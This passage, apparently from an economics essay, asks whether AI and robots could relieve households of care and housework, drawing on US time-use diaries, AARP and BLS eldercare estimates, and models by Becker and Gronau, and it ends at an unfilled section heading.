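# Can AI relieve the shortage of time for care and housework?

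## The argument that AI will bring abundance to care and the home

Care and housework are the work of raising children, looking after people who are ill or frail, and keeping a home running. Families do much of it without pay. The heads of several leading AI companies predict that advanced AI will bring abundance, by which they mostly mean plentiful goods, energy, medicines and scientific discoveries. Elon Musk also expects robots to mind children and look after elderly parents. OpenAI expects care to remain a human job, and wants machines to take over enough other work that people have more time and money for care.

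A household might consist of two adults with full-time jobs, a daughter of two and a grandfather of eighty-four who has fallen twice this year. On a weekday morning, one adult dresses and feeds the child and takes her to nursery while the other helps the grandfather wash. Somebody has to stay within earshot of him for most of the day. In the evening, the adults make dinner, bathe the child, do a load of laundry and call the pharmacy about a prescription that hasn't arrived, and then the child wakes at three in the morning.

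If machine intelligence cost almost nothing, AI would probably take over the household's desk work first, such as dealing with the pharmacy, filing insurance claims and tax returns, and finding a plumber. *LifeVal* (2026), a benchmark that tests AI agents on everyday tasks like these, personalized using real ChatGPT histories, treats such errands as inputs into running a household. It lists three possible gains from making them cheaper: saved time, lower spending, and access for households that would otherwise go without. But lifting a grandfather out of the bath takes a person or a robot with hands. It is also an open question whether a child who wakes at three in the morning will accept a machine instead of a person.

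### What the words mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to do essentially all the cognitive work that people do. The definition leaves out physical work, which is much of the work in a house with a toddler and a frail man. The host of the World Economic Forum's Radio Davos podcast defines AGI more loosely, as "smarter than humans at just about everything", but intelligence alone doesn't enable a system to bathe an old man. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI". His October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes a system smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields, able to work alone for weeks at a time and to run as millions of copies. It has no body, though it can operate robots through a computer and might design new ones. AGI could therefore arrive well before a robot that bathes people safely, or it could lead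 to such a robot soon after.

Household production is unpaid work at home that provides things people use, such as meals, clean clothes and childcare. Care overlaps with it but is broader. In *What Care Produces*, the economist Nancy Folbre describes the output of care as the production, development and maintenance of human capabilities. Her "care sector" includes both paid and unpaid work, so it covers nursery workers as well as parents. Care can be active, such as washing a grandfather or reading to a child, or supervisory, such as listening for a fall while answering emails in the next room.

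Welfare here means how well people's lives go, not output, income or GDP. Welfare and GDP can differ widely at home because GDP mostly counts what people sell. If a parent gives up a job to look after a child, GDP falls by both the output of the job and the nursery's fee, though the child may be as well looked after as before. *A Worldview of Care & a New Economics* (Garlow and Slaughter, 2025) objects that current systems of measurement value care only narrowly. A forecast of fast growth is therefore not enough to show that life at home will improve, since the economy could double in size while parents are still woken as often at night.

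The idea of a welfare bottleneck describes that possibility. Such a bottleneck is something whose scarcity limits how much better off people can become, however plentiful other things are. Amodei reasons similarly about science. An air force needs both planes and pilots, he writes, and hiring more pilots does little if it has run out of planes. He lists what would hold back a world with unlimited intelligence: the speed of the outside world, missing data, inherent complexity, the limits that people and their laws impose, and physics. His examples come from laboratories and institutions, but the list also applies quite well to care and housework. For example, no amount of intelligence makes a two-year-old eat breakfast much faster. Amodei adds, however, that intelligence tends to make it possible to get around such limits in the long run.

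In the strictest case, a household needs goods (G) and human attention (A) in fixed proportions. Its welfare is then the smaller of the two, W = min(G, A), when both are measured in suitable units. If attention is scarcer, a hundredfold increase in goods adds nothing to welfare. Real households are more flexible, because a ready meal or a taxi can replace some of an adult's time. The more such substitutes there are, the less a shortage of attention limits welfare.

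### Who promises abundance

In *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World*, the economist Betsey Stevenson quotes promises of "radical abundance" from Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and "no scarcity" from Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla. She also attributes to Amodei the prospect that all humanity will live better than people in the wealthiest nations do now. Amodei is more guarded in his own essay, where he describes growth of 20% a year in the developing world as a "dream scenario" and says it is not the default. Five to ten years of such growth would raise sub-Saharan Africa to China's current income per person and much of the rest of the developing world above the current American level.

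Care and housework are not among the five areas Amodei is most excited about, which are physical health, mental health, poverty, peace and governance, and work and meaning. But if medicine lengthened the healthy part of life, the grandfather might not need help with washing at all, which would ease the shortage by reducing the need for care. It would not help with the two-year-old, who needs care even when healthy. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei restated the growth figure as a possible 10–20% a year, this time without confining it to poorer countries, and gave far more space to the danger that most people lose their economic security.

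Hassabis repeated the phrase "radical abundance" in February 2026. *Google’s Nobel-winning AI leader sees a ‘renaissance’ ahead* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that he described a "new golden era of discovery" within ten to fifteen years, with personalized medicine, new materials, fusion or better solar power, and eventually travel to the stars. His description does not include housework.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, makes the most general claim. In *The Gentle Singularity*, published in June 2025, he wrote that intelligence and energy will become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s, and that with those two and good governance "we can theoretically have anything else". This follows only if intelligence and energy are the bottleneck. Altman calls them the fundamental limiters on human progress, which may well be true of progress in general without being true of looking after a toddler for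 an evening. He also writes in the essay that people are "hard-wired to care about other people" and don't care very much about machines.

Of these four, only Musk says that robots could look after children. At a Tesla event in October 2024 he said that the company's humanoid robot, Optimus, could "be a teacher, babysit your kids", walk the dog and mow the lawn. The robots on show danced, waved and handed things out, according to The Dallas Morning News' *A robot to babysit your kids?* (2024). At Davos in January 2026, according to the World Economic Forum's transcript, he predicted that there would be more robots than people and that everyone would want one to watch over their children, "assuming it's very safe", and to look after elderly parents. He argued that care for the old is expensive and that there aren't "enough young people to take care of the old people". He expected Tesla to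 be selling humanoid robots to the public by the end of 2027.

Musk has a large financial stake in Tesla's Optimus robots. Axios reported in *Musk: 80% of Tesla value will be Optimus robots* (2025) that he expects them to make up 80% of the company's value eventually. Fortune (2026) noted in its account of the Davos talk that the robots kept falling behind their production schedule. The others also have products to sell, and Amodei concedes that AI companies praising AI's benefits can sound like propagandists.

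In his talk, Musk also makes an argument that should be considered separately from the sales pitch. Asked what would become of human purpose, he answered that you can't have both "work that has to be done" and abundance for all, because if only some people can do the necessary work, not everyone can have what it produces. This reasoning sets a very demanding standard for care, since necessary work remains and abundance is incomplete as long as the grandfather needs a human being to wash him.

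OpenAI takes nearly the opposite position on care. *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, from April 2026, proposes expanding jobs in care, education and community services as lasting, human-centered employment, and recognizing caregiving as economically valuable work. On this view, people would move into care work as machines take over other jobs.

### The argument in five premises

None of these authors sets out a full argument about the home. A full argument that capable machines will lead to better lives at home requires five premises.

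1. Care and housework take up a large share of human time.
2. Machines will be able to do them.
3. The person receiving care will be served about as well as before.
4. The person relieved of the work will be better off.
5. The relief will be affordable and will reach the people who need it.

Conclusion: AI will greatly raise welfare in care and the home.

The argument assumes that housework and care take a lot of time, and the possible benefit of AI depends on how much. If they took an hour a week, even perfect robots would save little time. Time diaries can roughly measure the hours, although the total depends on whether time spent listening in case someone falls counts as work.

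Whether machines will be able to do care and housework depends partly on robots, and Amodei's two essays differ on how soon robots will be capable enough. In 2024 he thought people would probably keep an advantage in the physical world "for a significant time". By 2026 he expected powerful AI to speed up the development of robots and then control them, so people might keep their advantage in physical work a little longer, but not much. Musk's forecast depends on the faster timetable. Without capable robots, AI would handle a household's paperwork, plan its meals and provide conversation, but people would still have to do the lifting and other physical work.

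The argument also assumes that the person receiving the help will accept it from a machine. This premise is close to trivial for laundry, but for the care of a child or an old man it may be the hardest of the five. Amodei is unsure how many tasks need a human touch but doubts that there are very many. He reports that many people find AI easier to talk to about personal problems than a therapist, and that his sister, ill during a pregnancy, found that Anthropic's model Claude had a better bedside manner than her care providers. These reports are some evidence about adults who want information and patience, but we can't infer much from them about a two-year-old who wants a particular person.

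Someone relieved of scrubbing the bath is probably better off. Reading to a child is different, because the adult may enjoy it, or value it without exactly enjoying it. Amodei thinks that meaning comes mostly from human relationships and connection. If so, a machine that took over the bedtime story might take away something the parent wanted to keep. The time saved can also be lost to extra work. Stevenson recalls that the first effect of washing machines and vacuum cleaners was higher standards of cleanliness.

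The optimists disagree about how to make AI's benefits widely affordable. Musk expects the benefits to spread by themselves, because AI companies will seek as many customers as they can and the price of AI keeps falling. Altman wants a deliberate effort to make superintelligence cheap and to keep any one company or country from holding too much of it, and Amodei wants progressive taxation. Musk's argument is stronger for software, which costs almost nothing to copy, than for robots, which each need metal, motors and someone to repair them. The households that most need help may also have the least money to pay for it, particularly if their members have cut their working hours to provide care.

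The argument may hold for some tasks but not others. Automating a task brings relief if the premises about machines, quality, relief and access are all true for that task, which could easily be the case for doing laundry but not for bathing someone.

### The direct route and the indirect route

The argument so far has been that machines could provide care themselves, which is the direct route. On the indirect route, machines do office work, factory work or housework, and people use the time or money they gain to provide care themselves or pay someone else to do it.

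Two adults have 336 hours a week between them. Suppose, using invented but plausible figures, that they spend 80 on paid work, 35 on housework and 40 on active care, leaving 181 for sleep and everything else. A robot that took over half of the care would free 20 hours, but it would have to be good enough to leave alone with the grandfather, and he would have to accept it. Even without such a robot, the adults would gain 16 hours if AI made them productive enough at their jobs for each to work 32 hours a week instead of 40 on the same pay.

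The second case resembles a proposal from OpenAI, which wants employers and unions to try 32-hour weeks "with no loss in pay" while output and service levels stay the same, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says AI could mean a 4-day week*. This is easier to arrange in an insurance office than in the child's nursery. If each member of the nursery's staff works eight hours less a week, the nursery has to hire more people to keep as many adults with the children as before.

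The indirect route can therefore succeed where the direct one fails, because the machines need only be good at something other than care. It also mostly removes the worry about quality, since a person still does the washing and the reading. Slaughter and Thompson (2024) propose a modest version of this, an AI assistant for caregivers that would free time and energy for "empathy, creativity, and connection". They add that finding out which parts of caregiving a machine can take over should teach us which parts ought to stay human. A single device can serve both routes. A robot that folds laundry relieves housework directly, and it relieves care indirectly if the adult who would have been folding sits down with the child.

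The indirect route depends less on technology and more on the economy and people's choices. The household has to share in the gains, through pay, shorter hours or public transfers. An adult who simply loses a job to AI has plenty of time but no income. If every family has more to spend and nobody leaves other work to provide care, families will mainly bid up what existing carers charge. This is close to what economists call Baumol's cost disease, the rise in the relative price of services whose productivity stands still while it grows elsewhere. The two adults also have to want to spend their sixteen hours on the child and the grandfather rather than on something else, such as sleep.

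## How much time housework and care take

The imaginary household with the two-year-old and the grandfather spent 35 hours a week on housework and 40 on active care. For real households, the best figures come from time diaries, in which people list what they did over a single day. The main US source is the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026), whose latest results cover 2025.

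### How a time diary works

The survey's interviewers telephoned about 6,100 people aged 15 and over during 2025, one from each household in the sample. Each person described the previous day from 4 a.m. to 4 a.m., listing each activity in order, how long it lasted, and usually where it happened and who else was there. Anyone who had done two things at once had to name the main one. The interviewers then asked when a child under 13 had been in the person's care, and which activities had also involved care for an older person.

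Suppose one of the two adults takes the call on a Tuesday and reports that she cooked for half an hour on Monday evening while the girl played on the kitchen floor and the grandfather sat in the next room. The Bureau records the half hour as food preparation. It also adds it to supervisory childcare and, if she says she was looking after the grandfather too, to eldercare. Adding the three totals together can therefore count the same time three times. Active childcare also looks smaller than many parents would expect, because the Bureau counts making a child's breakfast as a household activity and watching television with her as leisure.

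Asking people how many hours of childcare they did last week is simpler than collecting diaries but less reliable. The National Research Council's *Home Production* (2005) explains that people have to remember a longer period, differ in what they call childcare, and are tempted to report what they would like to believe about themselves. A diary reduces these problems but doesn't record what people are thinking about. If an adult worries about the grandfather's prescription all the way to work, her diary shows only a commute. The 2025 figures also lack diaries for September 30 to November 11 because of a government shutdown. The Bureau can't measure the effect, though it notes that time use has varied little by season in the past.

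### What counts as work

Time diaries record what people did, but researchers still have to decide which activities count as work. The usual test, which economists call the third-party criterion, comes from the economist Margaret Reid, who wrote in 1934 that "No person can consume for another". A task is work if you could pay someone else to do it for you, and consumption if you have to do it yourself to get the benefit. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the country's GDP, gives childcare as an example of work, because many parents pay for it, and watching television as an example of consumption, because nobody would pay another person to do it for them.

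Cooking counts as unpaid work because someone else, such as a restaurant, could do it for you, while eating does not. Cooking still counts if the cook enjoys it. Many people like their paid jobs too, as the National Research Council points out, and the national accounts still include their pay.

Breastfeeding is harder to classify. Families used to hire wet nurses, and anyone can give a baby a bottle of formula, so feeding the baby passes the test of whether someone else could do it. But a mother who values nursing her own child can't pay someone to do that for her.

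Playing with a child also meets the criterion, because a babysitter can do it. But the National Research Council hesitates to include childcare, since paid care may be "an especially imperfect substitute" for a parent's time. The criterion is even harder to apply to sitting with a dying parent. A family can pay a sitter to stay through the night, fetch water and call the nurse. But a daughter who wants to be with her father when he dies can't send anyone in her place, and he may want only her.

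An activity can therefore pass the test even when much of its value depends on who does it. The test is also little guide to what machines could do, because Reid's third party is a paid person. A family might be able to hire someone to sit with the grandfather even if a robot would be no substitute. Wood (1997), in *The First World/Third Party Criterion*, objects that the criterion judges unpaid work by an implicit market standard. By that standard, sitting up with a dying father counts as work mainly because some people are paid to do it.

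### Housework, shopping and paid work

Americans aged 15 and over spent an average of 2.0 hours a day on household activities in 2025 and 3.0 hours on paid work. Both averages include weekends, retired people and students, which is why the figure for paid work is so low. Full-time employees worked 8.1 hours on the days they worked. Household activities include cooking, cleaning, laundry, gardening, pet care, repairs, paperwork and other home upkeep. Shopping and care for other people bring unpaid work to 3.3 hours a day, the same as paid work when commuting and job searches are counted as part of it.

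| Average hours a day, US, 2025 | All | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household activities | 1.99 | 1.58 | 2.38 |
| Shopping and using services | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| Care of household members | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| Care of people outside the household | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| All unpaid work | 3.32 | 2.69 | 3.92 |
| Paid work, with commuting and job search | 3.32 | 3.82 | 2.84 |

The unpaid total is slightly too high by Reid's test, because it includes about six minutes a day for things like haircuts and medical appointments, which nobody else can attend for you. Care and housework still seem to take up a large share of human time, as the first premise of the argument for abundance at home claims. Women do about an hour and a quarter more unpaid work a day than men and about an hour less paid work, so their totals are fairly close, at 6.8 hours for women and 6.5 for men.

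Time spent on housework is divided among many small tasks. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Time spent in detailed primary activities* gives an average of 34 minutes a day for preparing food and drink, 20 for indoor cleaning and 10 for laundry. A robot that did all the laundry would therefore save the average person only about 10 minutes a day, with women saving an average of 16 minutes and men 4.

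Women also do more unpaid work than men in Britain and Australia. *Time use in the UK*, from the Office for National Statistics, put unpaid work at 3 hours 37 minutes a day for women and 2 hours 43 minutes for men, based on nine days in autumn 2023. Australia's 2024 survey found 4 hours 53 minutes for women and 3 hours 52 minutes for men, according to Women's Agenda's *ABS Time Use Survey reveals women still carry bulk of unpaid work*. Both countries include volunteering, which the American total above leaves out, but the surveys differ in other ways, so these figures are weak evidence that Australians do much more housework than the British. The gap between the sexes is more comparable, at roughly an hour a day in all three countries.

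### Active and supervisory childcare

Population averages understate how much time childcare takes in homes with young children. Adults who live with a child under 6 spend an average of 2.3 hours a day on active care, 2.8 for women and 1.7 for men. Nearly an hour of that is physical care such as bathing and feeding, 34 minutes is play, 13 minutes is travel and only about 4 minutes is reading. If the youngest child is 6 or older, active care falls to 47 minutes a day.

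Supervisory care takes much longer than active care. Adults living with a child under 13 have a child in their care for 5.1 hours a day while mainly doing something else. Those with a child under 6 do so for 5.3 hours a day, more than twice as long as they spend on active care. At weekends this rises to 7.7 hours. The Bureau never counts the same hour as both kinds of childcare, so adding the two gives the total time that adults with a child under 6 are in charge of a child, which is about seven and a half hours a day, or 53 hours a week.

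The constraint on parents could be larger or smaller than this. The Bureau stops counting supervisory care once the last child has gone to bed, although a parent who is the only adult at home still can't go out. But if two parents spend Saturday afternoon at home with their daughter, both may report her as in their care, even though one parent would be enough.

During the 5.1 hours of supervisory care, adults spend 1.9 hours on leisure, 1.2 on household activities and 0.7 on eating and drinking. If a robot did all the chores in those 1.2 hours, the parent could sit down or read to the child, but somebody would still have to be in the house. The parent could leave only if they trusted a machine or another person to be responsible for the child.

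In the diaries, two employed adults living with a child under 6 together spend an average of about 21 hours a week on household activities, 8 on shopping and 27 on active care for household members. The imaginary couple's 35 hours of housework and 40 of care are on the high side for parents of a small child, but they also have a grandfather who needs help washing.

### Care of older people

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Unpaid Eldercare in the United States* (2025) combines diaries from 2023 and 2024. It estimates that 38.2 million people, 14% of the population aged 15 and over, provided unpaid care for someone aged 65 or older with a condition related to aging. The estimate includes only people who had given care more than once in the previous three or four months. On any given day, 28% of them gave care, and those who did averaged 3.9 hours.

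Nearly four-fifths of these carers look after only people they don't live with, and they average 32 minutes a day. Those who care only for someone in their own household average 3.2 hours a day, and those who care only for a spouse or partner average 4.6 hours. Even the 4.6-hour figure may be too low. The Bureau notes that a wife who has always cooked dinner may not think of it as eldercare, even after her husband has become unable to cook for himself.

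Carers spend more of their caring time keeping the person company than doing anything else. On a day when they give care, they spend 1.3 hours of that time on leisure, including 41 minutes of television, and another 19 minutes on eating and drinking. Household activities such as cooking and cleaning take 53 minutes. Physical care, such as help with washing, takes about 16 minutes, or 7% of the total. The rest includes shopping, travel, medical care and help with another household's chores.

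Physical care can restrict a carer's day even when it takes little time. If the grandfather can't get to the toilet without help, someone has to be nearby all day, though the help itself may take ten minutes. A robot that could safely help him there might free far more time than the diaries record for physical care. A robot that cleaned his kitchen would save some work, but he would still need someone to help him to the toilet.

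Women make up 55% of these carers. On days when they give care, women and men spend about the same time on it (4.0 and 3.8 hours), but women do 20 minutes of housework as part of their care and men do 7. Women are also more than twice as likely to give physical care to an adult they live with (17% compared with 8%), while men spend more of their time watching television with the person they look after.

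### Why estimates of family care differ so much

The Bureau's figures imply a yearly total for the country:

38.2 million carers × 0.28 × 3.9 hours × 365 days ≈ 15 billion hours

In *Economic Value of Family Caregiving Reaches $1 Trillion Dollars Annually* (2026), AARP, the American organization for people over 50, estimates that family care of adults takes 49.5 billion hours a year, more than three times the 15 billion given above. That is the work of nearly 24 million full-time employees. By the same conversion, 15 billion hours is the work of about 7 million.

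Part of the gap comes from definitions. AARP counts care for adults of any age, while the Bureau's eldercare figures leave out, for example, a mother looking after a disabled daughter in her twenties. AARP also counts more carers, 59 million against the Bureau's 38.2 million, but this explains less of the gap than it appears to. According to AARP, only about 37 million of the 59 million give care in any month, which is close to the Bureau's number.

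The larger difference is in hours per carer. AARP's carers average 27 hours a week, while the Bureau's average about 1.1 hours a day, or seven and a half hours a week. Carers in AARP's survey report their own hours, and nearly a quarter reported 40 or more a week (*New Report Reveals Crisis Point for America’s 63 million Family Caregivers*, 2025). People tend to exaggerate how regularly they give care when they report it from memory. Of those who told the Bureau's interviewers that they gave eldercare "daily", only 66% had given any on the day their diary covered.

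But carers who report very long hours may be right. AARP's *Family Caregivers Account for $1 Trillion in Essential Care* describes Lori Carter, who moved back to her childhood home to look after her 93-year-old mother and is effectively on duty around the clock. She could truthfully report far more hours than a diary would show, because the Bureau never counts time asleep as eldercare, even if the carer is listening for a call. The 15 billion hours are probably the better estimate of the time carers of older people spend on care while awake. AARP's figure also seems to reflect how long people feel responsible for someone, which a diary captures poorly.

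The age limit probably doesn't explain most of the gap. In the 2025 diaries, people spent an average of about 0.12 hours a day actively caring for or helping adults of all ages, or roughly 12 billion hours a year in total. That includes ordinary favors for healthy friends. An estimate near 49.5 billion hours must also include a great deal of time spent keeping people company, doing housework and being on call.

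### Putting a price on unpaid care

Unpaid care has no price, so economists have to estimate its value. The replacement-cost method values an hour of care at what the household would have to pay someone else to do the work. The opportunity-cost method values it at what the carer could have earned in that hour.

*Americans' Unpaid Caregiving is Worth More Than $1 Trillion Each Year* (2026), by the American advocacy group National Partnership for Women & Families, values unpaid care at its replacement cost, which is what it would cost to hire someone to do it. In the 2025 diaries, people aged 15 and over averaged 234 hours a year of active care for children and adults, and women did 62% of the total. The group values each hour at $17.10, midway between the average wage of childcare workers and that of home health and personal care aides. This comes to about $4,000 per person and more than $1.1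 trillion for the country, or 3.6% of GDP.

Valuing care at its opportunity cost, or what carers could earn in paid work, would give a much higher figure. The median full-time employee with a single job earned about $1,320 a week in 2025, or $33 an hour for a 40-hour week. At that rate, the same hours of care would be worth about $2.1 trillion. This is only a rough upper estimate, because many carers have no job or earn less than the median.

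Neither method is fully satisfactory. Under opportunity cost, a bath becomes more valuable when the better-paid parent gives it, though the child is no cleaner. Replacement cost avoids this but assumes that an amateur works as well as a professional. The National Research Council therefore recommends adjusting the professional's wage for the household member's skill:

value of an hour = b × specialist's wage

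The value of b is usually between zero and one. It is close to one for making toast and may be near zero for plumbing. It can arguably be negative, as with a professor the Council mentions, who got a plumbing tool stuck in his toilet and had to call a plumber. The Council also allows that b occasionally exceeds one. This could be true of care, since a parent has less training than a nursery worker but knows the child better.

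The $1.1 trillion leaves out housework and all supervisory care, and including supervision would raise it considerably. At $17.10 an hour, 5.1 hours of supervision a day comes to nearly $32,000 a year for each adult living with a child under 13. Adding this to the value of other unpaid work could count the same hour twice, since the adult may have been cooking while supervising. The Council's rule is to count each hour of a person's time only once and, if necessary, divide it between the tasks. If watching a child is worth twice as much as doing the laundry, an hour spent doing both counts as 40 minutes of childcare and 20 of laundry.

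AARP's total of $1.01 trillion and the National Partnership's similar figure measure mostly different care. AARP counts only care for adults and values 49.5 billion hours at $20.41 each, while the National Partnership's hours go mostly to children. At AARP's rate, the 15 billion hours of eldercare in the diaries would be worth only about $0.3 trillion. Growth in AARP's total can also mislead, because AARP raised its value of an hour from $16.59 to $20.41 between its last two reports. That change would have increased the total by almost a quarter even if families had given no more care.

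BEA's accounts of household production cover housework and childcare. When BEA adds the value of this work to GDP, the work makes up 16% of the enlarged total for 2024, and 30% of consumer spending enlarged in the same way. The accounts value care by the hour and don't measure its quality, so half an hour spent washing a grandfather has the same value whether he enjoys it or is frightened throughout.

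## What an hour of relief is worth

A wage rate puts a price on an hour of unpaid care, but it doesn't measure how much better off someone would be without that hour of work. The argument for abundance at home holds only if the person relieved of the work gains from it. That depends on what they do with the hour, how they felt about the task, what the machine costs, and how well it serves the child or the old man.

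### Time as part of the price

Becker (1965), in *A Theory of the Allocation of Time*, gave economists their standard model of how households use time. In his model, a household buys goods and combines them with its own time to produce the things it actually wants. Seeing a play takes actors, a theatre and the playgoer's evening, and a night's sleep takes a bed, a house and several hours. The full price of anything therefore has two parts:

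full price = cost of the goods + (hours used × value of an hour)

Becker values an hour at what the person could have earned in it, because people can turn time into goods by working longer. Suppose a home-cooked dinner needs $12 of ingredients and an hour and a half of shopping, cooking and washing up, while an equally good takeaway costs $40 and takes a quarter of an hour. If an hour is worth $20, the full price, including time, is $42 for the home-cooked meal and $45 for the takeaway. If an hour is worth $33, the home-cooked meal comes to $61.50 and the takeaway is cheaper at $48.25. A kitchen robot that left only a quarter of an hour of human work would cut the better-paid person's price for the home-cooked meal to $20.25 plus the cost of the robot.

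Savings like this can be large without appearing in economic statistics. In the 1920s many American men still went to a barber to be shaved. Safety razors and electric razors let them shave at home, which saved the journey and the wait. Becker points out that the productivity figures for barbers' shops showed little progress and never included this gain.

The wage is only a rough guide to the value of time at home, because a parent on a fixed salary can't earn more by working another half hour at eight in the evening. Becker accepts that time is often worth less at night and at weekends because many firms are closed. His model also treats time only as a cost, which is a more serious limitation for care. The household in the model values having a clean child, but whether the parent enjoyed giving the bath makes no difference.

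### Why childcare is neither housework nor leisure

Becker saw little need to separate housework from leisure, but Gronau (1976) restored the distinction in *Leisure, Home Production and Work* with a simple test. Work at home is something you would rather have somebody else do for you if the cost were low enough, whereas you can hardly enjoy your leisure through a substitute. Reid's third-party criterion is similar, but it depends on whether another person *could* do the task rather than whether you would want them to. Gronau's test is more useful for judging what people would hand to a machine.

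In Gronau's model, H hours of work at home produce goods and services worth f(H), and each extra hour produces less than the one before. Someone with a paid job does best to go on working at home until the last hour produces just as much as an hour's wage (W) would buy:

f′(H) = W

Higher wages reduce housework because buying a service becomes a better deal than doing the work oneself. A machine that provides the same service at a lower price has a similar effect. An employed person who receives extra income from another source, such as a public payment funded by AI profits, cuts paid hours and takes more leisure but does as much housework as before.

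In Gronau's model, an hour of housework is no more or less pleasant than an hour of paid work. Gronau expected critics to attack this assumption and conceded that people clearly enjoy or dislike childcare, cooking and gardening in themselves. He called playing with a child a borderline case. He noted that much of the pleasure of having children may come from having them around while doing something else, which his equations can't represent.

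In *Parental Education and Parental Time With Children* (2008), Guryan, Hurst and Kearney tested whether parents treat childcare more like housework or leisure. They used American time diaries from 2003 to 2006 from 22,693 parents aged 21 to 55. Better-educated parents can usually earn more, so on Becker's reasoning they give up more earnings for each hour with a child. These parents do spend less time on housework and leisure, but more on childcare. Among mothers with jobs, those with more than a college degree spent 6.4 hours a week more on active childcare than those who hadn't finished high school, 4.4 hours less on housework and shopping, and 4.8 hours less on leisure, which here includes sleep and meals. These figures adjust for the mother's age and marital status and for the number and ages of her children. More-educated parents also spent more time on childcare in all 14 countries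 in the study.

Guryan and colleagues conclude that economists should treat childcare as a category of its own. The parents best able to pay for substitutes give the most active care themselves. They may enjoy it more than other uses of their time, or they may think a nanny would do it worse. The reason matters because a very good machine would resolve the worry about quality but wouldn't replace the enjoyment parents lose by handing over the care.

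### A formula for the gain

Suppose someone spends h hours a week on a task and a machine takes it over. The person loses whatever they got out of doing it and gains whatever they do instead. The household pays for the machine, and the person the task is for may be served better or worse than before. The weekly gain is:

G = h(v − b) − c + q

Here v is the value of an hour in its new use, and q is the change in value to the person served. The process benefit, b, is the enjoyment or meaning a person gets from an hour of doing the task, apart from its result, and it is negative for disliked tasks. (It is unrelated to the National Research Council's b, which adjusts a wage for skill.) The cost of the machine, c, includes the time somebody spends supervising it. The hours saved should exclude any that people use up by raising their standards, as they did with earlier household machines.

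The money values below are invented to show how the formula works.

| Illustrative weekly figures | h | v | b | c | q | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laundry | 3 hours | $20 | −$5 | $30 | −$2 | $43 |
| Bedtime reading | 2 hours | $20 | $30 | $5 | −$10 | −$35 |
| Night-time care of a parent with dementia | 10 hours | $25 | −$10 | $150 | $0 | $200 |

Laundry is the easy case. The adult is glad not to do it, so each hour saved is worth $25, which is $20 for the new use of the time plus $5 for avoiding the chore. The $30 cost is $20 for the robot plus $10 for the half hour spent fixing its mistakes. The robot occasionally shrinks a jumper, but nobody much minds whether a person or a robot does the laundry.

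A household that hands all its bedtime reading to a machine loses, even though the machine is almost free. If the machine cost nothing and the child liked it just as well, the household would still lose $20 a week, because the parent would be giving up time worth $30 an hour for time worth $20. But $30 is an average over the week. On a night when the parent has a fever, b might be −$10, and half an hour of relief would be worth $15 before counting the machine's cost or the child's disappointment. A parent who can choose which nights to hand over may therefore benefit from the machine.

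Suppose the grandfather develops dementia and gets up several times a night, and one of the adults spends ten hours a week settling him. If a machine did this instead, that adult could sleep. Becker counts some sleep as "productive consumption" because it contributes to what people can earn, and here it is worth $25 an hour. The machine costs $100 a week, and two hours of false alarms cost another $50. The gain is large, at $200 a week, if the grandfather accepts the machine as readily as he accepts his family, but it disappears if the machine frightens him badly enough to outweigh that amount. It is strange to measure an old man's fear in dollars, but any family choosing between broken sleep and a machine has to make some such comparison.

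The gain also depends on how much of the work the machine does. If it could settle him only half the time, h would fall to five and the gain to $25. A device that only detects that he is out of bed and wakes his daughter saves her hardly any time, although she may worry less.

### How parents feel about time with children

Parents report that playing with and teaching their children are among their more enjoyable activities, particularly compared with housework. Guryan and colleagues cite studies from 1985 to 2007 as evidence, including one by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and others. The findings suggest that b is positive for play and reading and lower for most household chores.

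We can't extend this to childcare as a whole. In the 2003–2006 diaries, mothers averaged 14.0 hours of active childcare a week, and 7.7 of those went on basic care such as feeding, changing nappies, washing and rocking a child to sleep. The reports of enjoyment apply especially to play and teaching, which take up less of the time. An average rating also obscures the effect of tiredness, since a parent may enjoy the first half hour of rocking a baby but find the third unbearable.

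Enjoyment and meaning can differ too. A parent may be bored by the fourth reading of the same book and still be glad not to have missed it. In a survey of 1,200 American parents in 2000 and 2001, which Guryan and colleagues also cite, 47.6% said they spent too little time with their youngest or only child, and only about 5% said they spent too much. Some may have felt obliged to say they spent too little. But if the answers are sincere, being with a child is a valuable use of an hour saved elsewhere, and that is a reason to favor machines that take over other work.

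### What family carers gain and lose

Researchers have tried to directly measure the process benefit of looking after a relative. *Process utility from providing informal care* (2005) surveyed 950 Dutch carers, who rated how happy they were and how happy they would be if someone else took over the care, all else being equal. The difference measures what they gain from providing the care themselves, apart from knowing that their relative is well looked after. The survey found that 48.2% gained something, and that carers on average expected to be less happy if they handed the work over.

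This is fairly strong evidence against assuming that care is simply a burden. The test is demanding, because a carer who also imagines the free evenings is comparing b with v, and would keep the work only if it were worth more to her than the free time. But the answers are predictions, and people who have been caring for years may find it hard to imagine life without it. Slightly more than half of the carers reported no positive benefit. Answers varied with the carer's age, sex, relation to the patient, sense of burden and hours of care.

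A smaller study shows how satisfaction and strain can go together. *Care-related Quality of Life of informal caregivers of the elderly* followed 123 people who were looking after someone with a broken hip. They rated their well-being at 7.6 on average and expected it to fall to 6.8 if another person took over. That average came from a divided group:

- 31.1% expected to be less happy if they handed over the care.
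- 48.4% expected no difference.
- 20.5% expected to be happier.

Almost all the carers got some satisfaction from caring. Yet six months after the fracture, 47.5% had some physical health problems, 34.1% had mental health problems, and 40.9% had trouble fitting care around their own daily activities. These percentages had hardly improved since the first month. The study had no comparison group of people without caring duties, so we can't tell how many of the health problems came from caring.

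Both surveys asked about handing over the work entirely, while a household machine would more often take over part of it. A daughter who would hate to see a stranger take charge of her father might still be glad if somebody else got up for him one night a week. *Influence of medical care tasks on subjective burden and gain* looked at partial relief among people caring for older relatives. Those who had someone to take over for about a week felt less burdened (a standardized coefficient of −0.20) and reported slightly more personal gain from caring (0.07). Carers with helpful relatives may be better off in other ways, so the help may not explain the whole difference. Still, the result is some evidence that a rest from caring does not reduce what people get out of it.

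### Experiments with buying time

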